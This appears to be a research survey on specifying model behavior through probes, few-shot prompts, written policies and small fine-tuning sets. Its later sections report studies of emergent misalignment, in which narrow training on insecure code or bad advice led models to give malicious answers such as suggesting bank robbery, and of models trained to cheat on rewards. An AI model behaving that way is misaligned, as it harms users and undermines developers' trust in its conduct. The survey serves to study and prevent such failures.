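Probes of the same type trained on real examples from the test distributions reached about 0.98 for all three behaviors, so instruction-following was not inherently harder to detect. Checkervarty's tests covered several different instruction-following failures: a model could refuse without reason, give a biased answer when asked for an objective one, contradict a document, stick to an earlier answer after receiving new information, or embellish a text.

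A probe trained and tested on the same kind of conversation needed only about 7 to 11 synthetic examples to make half of its eventual gain, for all three behaviors. The behaviors differed in how well training on one kind of conversation transferred to other kinds. A probe trained on one kind of high-stakes conversation scored an AUROC of 0.98 on the others, compared with 0.86 for harmful replies and 0.80 for instruction-following. Checkervarty attributes 79% of the gap in data needs between instruction-following and the other two behaviors to this difference in transfer, or 66% when he used real examples.

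Adding examples could make a probe worse if they didn't cover the right kinds. When the prompts gave only a general definition of instruction-following, the AUROC of probes trained on data from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct fell from 0.78 with 80 examples to 0.71 with 590. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) likewise found that its misuse probes needed diverse training data to generalize.

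Deception also seems to come in several kinds. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) improved AUROC by 0.032 with a single probe for all types of deception. Using the best probe for each type improved it by 0.108, although they chose those probes after seeing the results. Their experiments on synthetic data suggest that a developer who knows the type of deception in advance could achieve a similar gain.

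Checkervarty offers a way to estimate the data needed before deployment. The developer lists K kinds of conversation, generates examples of each, and measures T, the average AUROC of probes trained on one kind and tested on the others. A mixed set then needs about 1 + 2(K − 1)(1 − T) times as many examples as a single kind. For instruction-following, with six kinds and T = 0.80, the formula gives 3, while the measured ratio was about 5. The formula's estimate was within a factor of two for most of the kinds he tested, but it covers only the kinds of failure the developer has thought to list.

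## Behavior specified by examples in the prompt

A model given a few-shot prompt has to infer the rule behind the examples. Suppose a developer writes three examples, each a question about a drug dose followed by a polite refusal. The examples fit "decline questions about drug doses" and "decline medical questions" equally well. If a user then asks whether a rash needs a doctor, the model should decline only under the second rule.

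### What three examples imply

Bayes' rule describes how a learner should divide its belief between the candidate rules:

weight after the examples ∝ weight before × P(examples | rule)

Any rule that conflicts with an example gets zero weight, while every other rule keeps some. The probability of declining the rash question is the combined weight of the rules that cover it.

P(examples | rule) depends on how the author chose the examples. If the author drew them at random from all the questions the rule covers, each has a probability of 1/|h|, where |h| is the number of questions covered, and n examples have a probability of 1/|h|ⁿ. If dose questions make up a fifth of medical questions, each dose question is five times as probable under the narrow rule as under the broad one, and three are 5³, or 125, times as probable. Psychologists call this preference for narrower rules the *size principle*.

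But the author may have taken three convenient dose questions from a support log, and would have taken the same three with either rule in mind. The examples are then equally probable under both rules, so they favor neither, and adding three hundred more from the same log would not help.

| Weight before the examples | Chance of declining the rash question, random draws | Same, convenient cases |
|---|---|---|
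| Equal | 0.8% | 50% |
| 9 to 1 for the broad rule | 6.7% | 90% |

A learner usually can't tell which kind of author wrote the prompt, and even a little doubt weakens the evidence for the narrow rule. If there is a 10% chance that the author picked dose questions because they were convenient, the three examples favor the narrow rule by only about 9 to 1. More dose questions can never raise this above 10 to 1, because an author choosing for convenience would also produce a long run of them.

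One example about the rash is enough to choose between the two rules under either assumption, because the model would refuse the question under the broad rule and answer it under the narrow one. Even if one label in twenty is wrong, this example favors the correct rule by 19 to 1. An example in which the model answers a recipe question fits both rules, so it doesn't help choose between them. The rash question can't separate "decline dose questions" from "decline questions that contain a number", so that distinction needs its own example.

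### Whether language models weigh rules this way

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, derived a Bayesian account from the way models are trained. Documents tend to stay with one subject and one layout, so a model that predicts the next word well has to infer what kind of document it is reading. Xie and colleagues call this hidden property the concept, θ. A few-shot prompt resembles a document whose concept is the rule behind the examples, and the model's prediction averages over the possible concepts:

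p(output | prompt) = ∫ p(output | θ, prompt) p(θ | prompt) dθ

With n examples, the weight of a wrong concept relative to the right one changes by a factor of about exp(n·r), where r is the average log-likelihood ratio per example. If r is negative, the wrong concept's relative weight shrinks exponentially as n grows. For the broad rule in the drug example, r is −log 5, or −1.61, so three examples give exp(−4.83), which is 1/125 again. The size principle applies because each concept in this theory generates the questions as well as the answers, so a run of only dose questions is evidence against the broad rule.

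Unlike ordinary text, a prompt joins unrelated examples, and this mismatch introduces an error at every boundary between them. The proof holds only if the information each example carries about the concept exceeds that error. It also requires the right rule to be among the concepts the model learned in training, which is doubtful for a developer's idiosyncratic policy. The theory describes an idealized text generator, so whether real models follow the size principle needs testing.

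Psychologists test the size principle in people with the *number game*. A computer program produces 2, 16 and 4 by a hidden rule, and the participant judges whether it would also produce 12. There are 50 even numbers up to 100 but only 7 powers of two, so if the program draws at random, these three numbers are about 364 times as likely under the rule "powers of two" as under "even numbers". Padmanabhan, Misra and colleagues (2025), in *On Language Models' Sensitivity to Suspicious Coincidences*, gave the game to five models, the strongest of which was GPT-4o. They found no strong sign of the size principle with a plain prompt. Llama-3-8B accepted 85% of the candidate numbers, while people accepted 24%.

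GPT-4o could identify even numbers, primes and powers of two almost perfectly, but it didn't use this knowledge in its judgments. When the prompt listed the properties of every number before asking the question, those judgments came close to people's. Two worked examples that showed reasoning about such properties had a similar effect on GPT-4o, but not on the weaker models.

*Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models* (Bazigaran and Sohn, 2025) found that o1-mini, a reasoning model, made the opposite mistake. When it saw only one number, it rarely generalized beyond that number. With four numbers, it was about as close to an ideal Bayesian learner as people were. Of the simplified learners compared with o1-mini, the best match always adopts the single rule that makes the examples most probable, which for one example is a rule covering only that number. The worst match ignores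 how many numbers each rule covers.

These results suggest that, given the three dose questions, one model could decline far too many requests and another could decline only near copies of the examples. Both studies used models from 2024, so the errors may be smaller now. Human behavior is also an imperfect standard. *Evidence for the size principle in semantic and perceptual domains* (Peterson and Griffiths, 2017) found broad support for the principle, but in Bazigaran and Sohn's analysis, a learner that ignores size matched people slightly better than the standard Bayesian learner did.

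### What changing the order costs

Language models often change their answers when the examples in a prompt are reordered. Exact Bayesian inference that treats the examples as an unordered set would give the same answer in any order, so the models can't be performing it. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) cites 2024 tests that found further violations of Bayesian inference, and proposes a way to stabilize the models' predictions.

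*LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization* (Chlon, Khamis and colleagues, 2025) measures how much these violations worsen predictions. Qwen2.5 models predicted the next symbol in random sequences for which the ideal prediction could be computed. After 256 symbols from a two-symbol source, the 7-billion-parameter model's loss was only 0.020 bits per prediction above the ideal, and the 14-billion-parameter model's was 0.011 bits above. The models' predictions were also closer to the Bayesian prediction than to the raw symbol frequencies, especially when the models had seen few symbols. For tasks this simple, the Bayesian account is therefore a good approximation, though not exactly true.

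Chlon and colleagues also prove that averaging a model's predictions over several orders of the examples never increases the expected loss. Suppose refusal is correct, and the model gives it a probability of 0.9 with the examples in one order and 0.5 in another. The loss, −log p, averages 0.40 over the two orders. Averaging the probabilities first gives 0.7, and a loss of 0.36. A developer can therefore gain some stability by running each query with several orders and averaging the predictions, as long as the order itself carries no meaning.

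### How much order, choice and format matter now

Zhao and colleagues reported in 2021 that reordering the examples in a prompt could change GPT-3's accuracy by tens of percentage points, and Lu and colleagues reported in 2022 that a bad order could reduce a model to near-random guessing. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) cite both studies in *Order Matters*, which measured the effect again on newer models. For each task, such as sorting news by topic or solving math problems, they drew 10 sets of examples, put each set in 10 different orders, and tested every prompt on 500 questions. The table gives the standard deviation of accuracy, in percentage points.

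| Model | Same examples, new order | New examples, same order |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| Llama 3 8B | 2.8 | 3.9 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 1.6 | 2.6 |
| GPT-5 nano | 2.3 | 2.0 |
| Average of all 15 models | 2.0 | 2.3 |

A standard deviation of 2 points implies a gap of about 6 points between the best and worst of ten prompts. This is much smaller than the gaps reported for GPT-3, but the comparison is rough because the tasks differ and the early reports emphasized extremes. The order of the examples mattered nearly as much as the choice of examples, so a developer who tries different examples but keeps their order fixed will miss about half of the variance.

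Li and colleagues could find a good order for the examples by testing many orders on separate labeled questions, and about 250 were enough. A developer with five examples of a rare behavior doesn't have that many. Borrowing an order from another task didn't work either, since the best order for one set of math problems was no better than average on another.

As with steering vectors, single inputs can change substantially even when the average does not. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) reports that reordering twelve examples leaves a model's average preference for the correct label unchanged. But on half of the prompts, the preference moves by more than one nat, which changes the odds by a factor of at least 2.7. The paper attributes the stable average to 24 components that counteract a pull toward the most recent label. With those components disabled, the model prefers whichever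 label came last. Further training on prompts with many examples did not strengthen them.

The same pattern appears in much stronger models when the prompt contains irrelevant text. In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang put about 10,000 tokens of made-up words before benchmark questions. GPT-5.5's average accuracy changed by at most 0.9 points on each of four benchmarks. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, average accuracy rose by 0.6 points, but accuracy on individual questions changed by an average of 4.9 points, and it fell by 12.2 points on the worst-affected tenth. They ran these tests with reasoning switched off. In further tests, more reasoning reduced the effect but didn't remove it. The affected questions were different for every model, so a developer can't find one model's fragile questions by testing another model.

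Formatting has caused the largest swings. *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (2023) compared formats that differed only in details such as spacing and capitalization, and found gaps of up to 76 points on some tasks. *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (2025) found that changing only the character that separates the examples could move accuracy by 30 points. Both figures are worst cases, and some of the loss may come from the scoring. In 140,000 answers from four models, *Format Sensitivity Index* (2026) found that differences in accuracy between formats depended strongly on how often the scoring program could read the answer. Sensitivity also varied sharply between models.

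*Brittlebench* (2026) changed the wording of benchmark prompts and found that every model it tested lost accuracy, including leading ones. For Claude Opus 4.5, word-level changes reduced accuracy more than ten times as much as paraphrases did. GPT-5, with minimal thinking, had the largest absolute losses.

On familiar tasks, the problem has shrunk from tens of points of average accuracy to a few, but it has shrunk less for individual answers. The evidence on example order is more limited, because Li and colleagues did not test full-size GPT-5 or any Claude model. Benchmarks may also understate the problem, because models can already interpret a math question without examples, which leaves the examples little to define. Their order and choice could matter more when they are the only definition of an unusual refusal policy.

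### Written rules against examples

A developer can avoid some of the guessing by stating the rule. The most direct comparison of rules with examples comes from content moderation. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) labeled 4,000 posts from the social network Bluesky as safe or unsafe and asked models to do the same. The prompt contained either a written policy of about 3,000 words or past moderation decisions, with ten for each type of violation and ten for safe posts.

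The table shows results on 1,000 randomly chosen posts. Precision is the share of flagged posts that were unsafe, and F1 combines precision and recall into one score with a maximum of 1.

| Model | Written policy: precision / recall / F1 | Examples: precision / recall / F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 | 0.55 / 0.67 / 0.60 | 0.53 / 0.67 / 0.59 |
| Gemma 4 | 0.42 / 0.67 / 0.52 | 0.31 / 0.92 / 0.47 |
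| GPT-5.6 | 0.31 / 0.58 / 0.41 | 0.27 / 0.88 / 0.42 |

Majumdar and colleagues conclude that the best models do about equally well with either. Their F1 scores are similar, but GPT-5.6 applied a different definition of "unsafe" in each case. With examples, it caught far more of the unsafe posts but also raised more false alarms. Gemma 4 changed in the same way. Only 2.7% of the random posts were unsafe, so each recall figure is based on fewer than 30 posts, and small differences in recall mean little.

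The examples may have encouraged the broader definition. In a sample of posts that Bluesky had flagged, the annotators judged about one in six to be safe, so some of the posts that the prompt presented as violations were probably safe. Processing the examples also took more computation, partly because many contained images. Gemma 4 ran about 6.5 times slower with the examples than with the policy, and labeling with GPT-5.6 cost 32 times as much.

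Typical examples of each violation worked best for most models. Past violations that closely resembled the post under review worked much worse, because the models then flagged too many posts, often as rude. A likely reason is that the prompt for a harmless post included similar violations but no similar safe posts, since only the violations were chosen for their resemblance to it.

Similar cases can work very well in a different design, such as that of *Case as Judge* (2026), which retrieves 16 past cases and chooses the category by a vote among them, with "safe" as one option. Its precision for hateful content was 88.0%, compared with 65.4% for a fixed set of examples in a prompt and 50.9% for no examples. Recall rose by a similar amount. The gain over fixed examples does not come from retrieval alone, because the vote also replaces the language model's own judgment.

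Detail matters in a written policy too. When Majumdar and colleagues gave the models only each violation's name and a short description, the models flagged far too much. Adding specific rules and exceptions roughly halved the flagging rate and raised F1 by up to 25%. For smaller models, *Open-Domain Safety Policy Construction* (2026) found that a policy drafted automatically from web research beat both bare definitions and human-written examples in all five areas it tested. With Llama 3.1 8B, the drafted policy raised average F1 from 0.752 to 0.792.

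Writing the rule down does not remove all ambiguity. Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5 received the same policy but disagreed on some posts, for instance over whether crude language was rude or acceptable. Two of the researchers independently judged which model's decision was better in these cases, and they agreed only slightly more than chance (a kappa of 0.27, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

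Repeating the query may not reveal that a rule is unclear. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (2026) removed necessary details from programming tasks and had models write ten programs for each. All ten programs behaved identically for 50% to 73% of the tasks, depending on the model and the version of the test. A developer who sees ten matching answers may conclude that the specification is clear, even though the model has consistently followed just one of several possible readings.

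Prior training can also limit what a prompt can define. Llama Guard, a safety classifier that Meta trained on its own list of harms, scored an F1 of 0.14 on the random posts when prompted with that list and 0.24 when prompted with Bluesky's policy. The general-purpose model it was built from scored 0.44 with the same policy.

### Using both together

Majumdar and colleagues did not combine the full policy with examples in their main experiments. The best evidence on combining them comes from a simpler behavior, writing an answer in a required format. In *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve*, Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave models worked solutions to grade-school math problems. Each solution ended with a special mark and the final number. Some prompts also described this format in words. The table shows accuracy for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The last column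 counts correct answers in any format.

| Examples in the prompt | Examples only | Examples and written format rule | Examples only, any format accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0% | 83.3% | 86.9% |
| 4 | 52.8% | 82.5% | 87.6% |
| 16 | 81.1% | 81.1% | 84.5% |

With one example, the model solved most of the problems but almost never used the format. Without a written instruction, it needed sixteen examples to do what it did with one example and the instruction. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct showed the same pattern, with its score rising from 10.6% to 79.0% when the instruction accompanied a single example.

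The number game supports the same conclusion, since GPT-4o followed the size principle only once the prompt listed the properties that a rule might use. In both cases, the prompt indicated in words which feature of the examples mattered. This suggests that a developer should write "decline questions about drug doses, but answer other medical questions" and use examples for cases that the sentence doesn't settle, such as a question about whether two drugs interact. None of these studies tested that combination on a refusal policy, so this is only a reasonable guess.

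### When more examples stop helping

The last column of the table above also shows that adding examples can lower accuracy. Qwen solved 88.6% of the problems with no examples and 84.5% with sixteen. The drop was larger for Mathstral, a model specialized in mathematics, which scored 83.8% without examples and at most 74.2% with human-written ones, even when the scoring ignored the format. When Pushkin and colleagues used Mathstral's own correct solutions as examples, it scored 83.6%.

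The problems were the same kind in each case, so most of the loss probably came from the style of the human-written solutions. Any feature of an example can influence the model's output, including its length, tone and layout, so a developer who borrows examples to define one behavior may change several others.

Examples with human-written solutions raised Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's score from 67.3% to as much as 80.3%, but "Let's think step by step" raised it to 81.4% with no examples. The examples seem to have helped mainly by prompting the model to show its work. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2025) likewise found that, for strong models, worked examples mostly align the output format, and leaving them out usually gives the highest accuracy. *Absurd World* (2026) found that examples consistently lowered accuracy on puzzles with altered everyday rules, though its explanation, that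 the models were unfamiliar with the prompting style, is only a guess.

For classification, a small set of examples often does as well as a large one. Dikaios, Perikos and Hatzilygeroudis (2026), in *How Many Examples, and Which Ones?*, asked five small models whether one sentence follows from another. A few examples that represented each possible answer matched or beat larger sets, although the result varied with the model and the dataset. When the prompt contained only one example, that example's label significantly changed the accuracy of most models. A single example can show only one of the possible answers, so it may bias the model toward that answer.

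*The Few-shot Dilemma* (2025) tested increasing numbers of examples in a task that sorts software requirements into types. Some models became less accurate beyond a certain number, even though the examples were relevant, and the best number varied by model. One possible explanation comes from the theory of Xie and colleagues, in which each example adds both information about the rule and some mismatch. Once the rule is clear, another similar example adds little except mismatch.

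Models that receive hundreds of examples become much less sensitive to the order of those examples, according to earlier work cited in *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals*. But the examples can still convey the wrong rule. If the author picked hundreds of dose questions for convenience, they would leave the rash question as unresolved as the three dose questions did.

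## Behavior set by training on a few examples

Fine-tuning on a few examples can change a model a lot, because the examples mostly select among behaviors it already has. They provide much less information about when the selected behavior should not apply.

### What one gradient step changes

Let θ stand for all the model's weights, and let (x, y) be one training example, a prompt and the wanted answer. A gradient step moves the weights in the direction that raises the probability of y fastest:

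θ_new = θ + η g(x, y), where g(x, y) = ∇ log P(y | x)

The learning rate η (eta) sets the size of the step. The model uses the same weights for every prompt, so the step also changes the probability of any other answer y′ to any other prompt x′. For a small step,

change in log P(y′ | x′) ≈ η g(x′, y′) · g(x, y)

The dot product is large when the two answers depend on the same weights in the same way. Training on the dollar item with the answer "B" could therefore make the model more likely to take 50 dollars today over 500 next month, to recommend dessert before dinner, or to answer "B" to a question about geography. The example doesn't indicate which of these the developer wants.

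A toy model shows why the change can be broad. Suppose the answers come from a mixture of two characters that the model learned from its training text, a careful adviser with a weight of 99% and a reckless one with a weight of 1%. The careful adviser gives a particular piece of dangerous medical advice with a probability of 1 in 10,000, and the reckless one with a probability of 1 in 10. By Bayes' rule, there is a 91% probability that the advice came from the reckless adviser. Training on it raises the reckless adviser's log-weight with a gradient of 0.91 − 0.01 = 0.90, out of a maximum of 1. Only the balance between the two characters has to change, and this also makes advice about money and mountaineering more reckless. To confine the recklessness to medicine, the model would need an extra rule tying the character to the subject, which would not fit the example any better.

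### Style from a thousand examples, or seven

*LIMA* (2023) proposed the *superficial alignment hypothesis*, an early version of the idea that training selects among behaviors the model can already produce. The hypothesis holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, the first stage of training on huge amounts of text, and that later training teaches it which formats to use with people. If so, a small set of examples should be enough for that later training. LIMA's set had 1,000 prompts on varied subjects, with answers that all shared the style of a helpful assistant.

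*Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) compared Llama-3 8B models trained on LIMA's 1,000 examples of style with others trained on 1,000 examples of either grade-school math or multi-step reasoning questions. The models trained on task examples did far better on those tasks.

A model can learn one person's style from even fewer examples. DITTO, the method in *Aligning Language Models with Demonstrated Feedback* (2024), trains a model on up to seven texts by one author. The rate at which DITTO's output won comparisons, on a scale where training on one text is 0%, rose to 5% with two texts, 11.9% with three and 15.4% with seven. The last four texts together added less than a third as much as the second and third.

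### Reinforcement learning on one problem

In ordinary fine-tuning, the developer supplies the answers. Reinforcement learning scores answers that the model writes itself, so it depends even more on what the model can already do. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small model specialized in mathematics, on a single problem about wind pressure on a sail. The model wrote solutions in groups of eight, and a program gave each one a reward r of 1 if its final answer matched the stored answer and 0 if it didn't. Training then made each solution more or less likely according to its *advantage*:

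Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

If one solution in eight is right, its advantage is positive and seven times the size of each wrong solution's negative advantage. If all eight are right or all are wrong, the rewards provide no signal.

Accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose from 36.0% to 72.8%. Training on one geometry problem from a pool of 1,209 problems gave 73.6%, the same as training on the whole pool.

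The model could nearly solve the sail problem before training. It gave the correct answer, 12.7, in 58% of attempts. The stored answer was 12.8, which the model gave in 6% of attempts, and changing it to 12.7 made little difference. When Yiping Wang and colleagues changed the stored answer to 4, a wrong answer that the model sometimes gave, the best accuracy on MATH500 was 57.0%. When they used a huge number that the model never guessed, the best accuracy was 64.4%. That run earned no rewards, so its gain must have come from another part of the training objective, which encourages varied outputs. On its own, this part raised accuracy to 63.4%.

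The model trained on only one example, the sail problem, but it attempted that problem 1,024 times per training step, or more than 1.4 million times over 1,400 steps. After that point, its solutions to the sail problem mixed correct steps with multilingual gibberish, while its solutions to other problems stayed readable and accurate.

Yiping Wang's team also picked promising problems by first training the model on all 1,209 and ranking them by how much its accuracy on each had varied. The choice of problem mattered less than it does for optimized steering vectors. When the team trained on each of 14 problems alone, 12 of them raised MATH500 accuracy by 28 to 38 points. Of the other two, one had a wrong stored answer and raised accuracy by 18 points, and one was too hard and raised it by 9.

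### What the result owed to the base model

Much of the improvement came from finishing answers properly. The untrained model put its final answer in the required box on only 60% of the MATH500 problems, and about 40% of its responses ended in repetition. Rewarding any readable final answer, right or wrong, raised accuracy to 65.4%. This gain was four fifths as large as the gain from rewarding correct answers, or two thirds as large when averaged over six benchmarks.

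Putting the sail problem and a solution written by the model into the prompt, without training, raised accuracy to 59.0%. The same prompt raised the 7-billion-parameter version's accuracy from 51.0% to 75.4%, close to the 79.2% reached with training.

The table shows average accuracy on the six benchmarks for five models, each trained on the sail problem or on the whole pool.

| Model | Untrained | One problem | 1,209 problems |
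|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 17.6 | 35.0 | 35.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 22.4 | 40.2 | 42.8 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 2.0 | 15.0 | 22.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 37.4 | 44.3 | 49.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 17.5 | 19.0 | 19.8 |

In every model, training on one problem produced between 59% and 95% of the gain from training on the full pool. But in Llama the full pool added only 2.3 points, so there was little gain for one problem to reproduce. All the figures are somewhat inflated because the researchers reported the checkpoint (a saved copy of the model from partway through training) that scored best on these same benchmarks.

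Later experiments used random rewards, which carry no information about whether an answer is correct. According to the review *Checking the Checkers* (2026), random rewards improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards, while Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse. One explanation is that Qwen had memorized the test. Given the first 60% of each problem, it could complete 54.6% of the MATH500 problems, while Llama 3.1 8B could complete 3.8%. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) found that only correct rewards gave consistent gains on newly written problems, which supports this explanation.

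*Mirage or Method?* (2025) disagrees, arguing that the surprising results appear wherever a model is already good at the kind of task, including on tasks with no sign of memorization. The dispute is unresolved, but both sides trace the improvement to something the model had before training. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) uses random rewards to test which skills a model already has.

The one-problem result looks weaker on newer questions. On AIME 2025, a contest held after the Qwen2.5 models came out, training on the sail problem raised the 1.5-billion-parameter math model's accuracy from 4.6% to 7.1%, a gain of less than one question out of 30. Memorization need not be the reason, because the contest is very hard and training on the full pool of problems raised accuracy only to 8.3%.

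Choosing a better example can produce larger gains. *One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026) reports that training on a single math problem improved reasoning in physics, chemistry and biology, and that a synthetic problem combining several disciplines worked better than natural ones. Improvement across subjects is useful to a developer who wants general competence.

### When narrow training produces broad misconduct

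The same breadth is dangerous when the examples show bad behavior. Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that GPT-4o gave malicious answers to unrelated questions after being fine-tuned on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code, an effect they called *emergent misalignment*. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts that secure code did not have this effect, and neither did insecure code that the prompts presented as educational. What the model learned therefore depended on the prompts as well as the answers.

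*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) extended the finding to bad advice in eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance, using 6,000 examples for each. The model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money. Models trained on good advice did not become misaligned.

They used a sparse autoencoder to compare GPT-4o's activations before and after fine-tuning. One feature, which they named the "toxic persona", had become more active in every misaligned model. In pretraining text, it is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding its direction to the original model's activations produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the misaligned models' activations suppressed such answers. This is good evidence for selection, because the autoencoder was trained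 on pretraining text and the feature already had this effect in the original model. But the toy mixture is too simple, since nine other features also affected misalignment, including several related to sarcasm.

Reinforcement learning that rewarded incorrect answers produced the same kind of misalignment in o3-mini, a reasoning model. A reward is a single number and can hardly convey a whole character, so Miles Wang and colleagues suggest that the training draws on a character the model already represents.

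### How much bad data it takes

Miles Wang's team kept the dataset at 6,000 examples and varied the share of bad ones. Mild misalignment appeared at 25% for health advice and at 75% for code, or about 1,500 and 4,500 bad examples. The toxic-persona feature became more active at 5%, when the misalignment score was still zero. The bad examples were mixed with good ones from the same subject, so these thresholds don't show what 1,500 bad examples would do alone.

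Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, tracked the effect during training in 12 open models. They trained each model on 5,400 insecure-code examples, using each example once, and trained a matching copy on secure code. They scored both copies' completions of 240 unfinished sentences for alignment, from 0 to 10, and measured emergent misalignment as the difference between the copies' scores. The table lists the five models in which this difference was statistically significant for at least one of two random seeds. The right-hand columns give about how many examples the model had been trained on at the last checkpoint without significant misalignment.

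| Model | Difference, seed 100 | Difference, seed 200 | Examples seen, seed 100 | Examples seen, seed 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 3.06 | 4.42 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Qwen3-235B | 1.02 | 1.21 | 3,100 | 1,500 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.99 (not significant) | 2.06 | – | 3,600 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 1.34 (not significant) | 2.29 | – | 4,600 |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 0.34 (not significant) | 1.00 | – | 4,100 |

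Changing the random seed halved the number of examples it took for misalignment to appear in Qwen3-235B, and doubled the size of the effect in Llama. A developer who trains one copy and finds no misalignment may just have had a lucky seed.

DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned at least 93% of the coding behavior after about 1,000 examples, before misalignment was detectable. Schreiber and Goldstein conclude that developers can usually avoid the problem by stopping early. The result doesn't show that 1,000 examples is a safe dataset size, because each example appeared only once. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of the number of examples from the effect of the number of weight updates, and 1,000 examples repeated five times might have had the same effect as 5,000. Training GPT-4o on all the data at 3% of its default learning rate reduced misalignment by about three quarters, which suggests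 that the amount of weight change matters too.

Early stopping also failed for reckless medical advice. All 12 models became misaligned, typically after learning less than 40% of the behavior. Some of the measured misalignment reflects overlap between training and test, since several of the test sentences concern safety and harm.

Small tests also add noise. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) compared pairs of training runs in which the run with the lower training loss scored higher than expected for misalignment or alignment. The gaps were 16 to 17 points out of 100 with 24 questions, but shrank to between 2 and 5 points with more than 200 questions. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) uses only datasets with at least 4,000 examples to guard against weak results from scarce training data. It also includes six datasets from work on "weird generalisation", but keeps them separate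 because the phenomenon may be distinct from emergent misalignment.

A small dataset can also reverse the effect. Miles Wang's team took the model that had learned to write insecure code and retrained it for 35 steps, with four good examples per step. Secure code reduced misaligned answers to 0.1%, and good health advice reduced them to 0.5%. But the model retrained on health advice was still more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code, so the health advice had reduced the broader misalignment more than the insecure coding.

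Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, question how real such quick repairs are. Qwen2.5-14B seemed to recover after 40 examples of safe financial advice, and then resisted being misaligned again. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the lengths matched, the rapid recovery largely disappeared and the model could be misaligned a second time. Later fine-tuning on a small dataset can also weaken ordinary safety training, even when the examples are harmless.

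### Why more examples do not draw the boundary

A developer might hope that a larger example set would teach the model to keep a behavior within its subject. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, found little sign of this. They trained five models on unsafe or sycophantic answers in one subject and measured how often the behavior appeared there and in other subjects. For each pair of subjects, the two rates followed approximately one line:

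Φ⁻¹(rate in the other subject) ≈ α + β Φ⁻¹(rate in the training subject)

Φ⁻¹ converts a rate into a position on the normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 90% becomes 1.28. Differences between runs in the number of examples, the learning rate, the length of training and other settings mostly moved a model along the line. More examples can make the behavior stronger in both places without separating them.

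The line may also explain why early stopping seems to work in some cases. The table uses a slope β of 0.6 and two made-up values of α.

| Rate in the training subject | Rate elsewhere, α = −1 | Rate elsewhere, α = −2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4% | 0.05% |
| 50% | 16% | 0.6% |
| 90% | 41% | 4% |
| 99% | 65% | 13% |

With α = −2.5, both rates rise together from the start, although the model seems to learn the narrow behavior first and spread it later. A small test would miss the 0.6%, which could explain the late onset with insecure code. This is a guess, because Mukherjee and colleagues did not train on code.

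Training choices other than the examples can change the slope. The slope from medical to do-it-yourself advice was 0.63 when training updated only the first three layers of a model, and 0.37 when it updated only the last three. For sycophancy, the choice of layers made almost no difference, and the behavior was about as common in new subjects as in the training subject.

The training method matters too. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites an experiment in which training a 32-billion-parameter model on insecure code activated a misaligned persona under low-rank adaptation, which trains a small set of added weights, but updating all the weights on the same data did not. The format of the training data also matters. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found that human-written documents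 did not reliably cause emergent misalignment, but synthetic questions and answers based on them did.

How far a behavior spreads also depends on which character the model plays during training. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) trained a model to cheat for rewards while a prefix cast it as a "Competitor". The cheating scored 34.6 points on a measure of how narrowly it stayed within that role. Another run first used 8,000 ordinary web texts to train the model to answer under the prefix as it normally would. After the same training in cheating, the behavior spread almost completely beyond the role, scoring 2.0. A behavior may therefore stay better contained if the model learns it in a role far from its usual one.

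A few examples are often enough to trigger a behavior, but even thousands may not determine where it stops. A model may become misaligned even when three quarters of its training dataset is good advice. Whether the same bad examples affect behavior beyond their subject can depend on the layers trained, the training method, the format and the role. Limiting the behavior to one subject takes examples from outside that subject, as when researchers confined bad medical advice to medicine.

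### Predicting the spread before deployment

Some predictions are possible from the data alone. *Concept Influence* (2026) describes earlier work that used persona vectors, directions in a model's activations that correspond to traits such as "evil", to identify training data that would cause a trait. In *TuneAhead*, Luo, Long and colleagues (2026) predict how well a model will do its task by combining descriptions of the dataset with measurements from a short trial run. They tested their predictions on more than 1,300 fine-tuning runs. However, a model can do its task well while misbehaving elsewhere.

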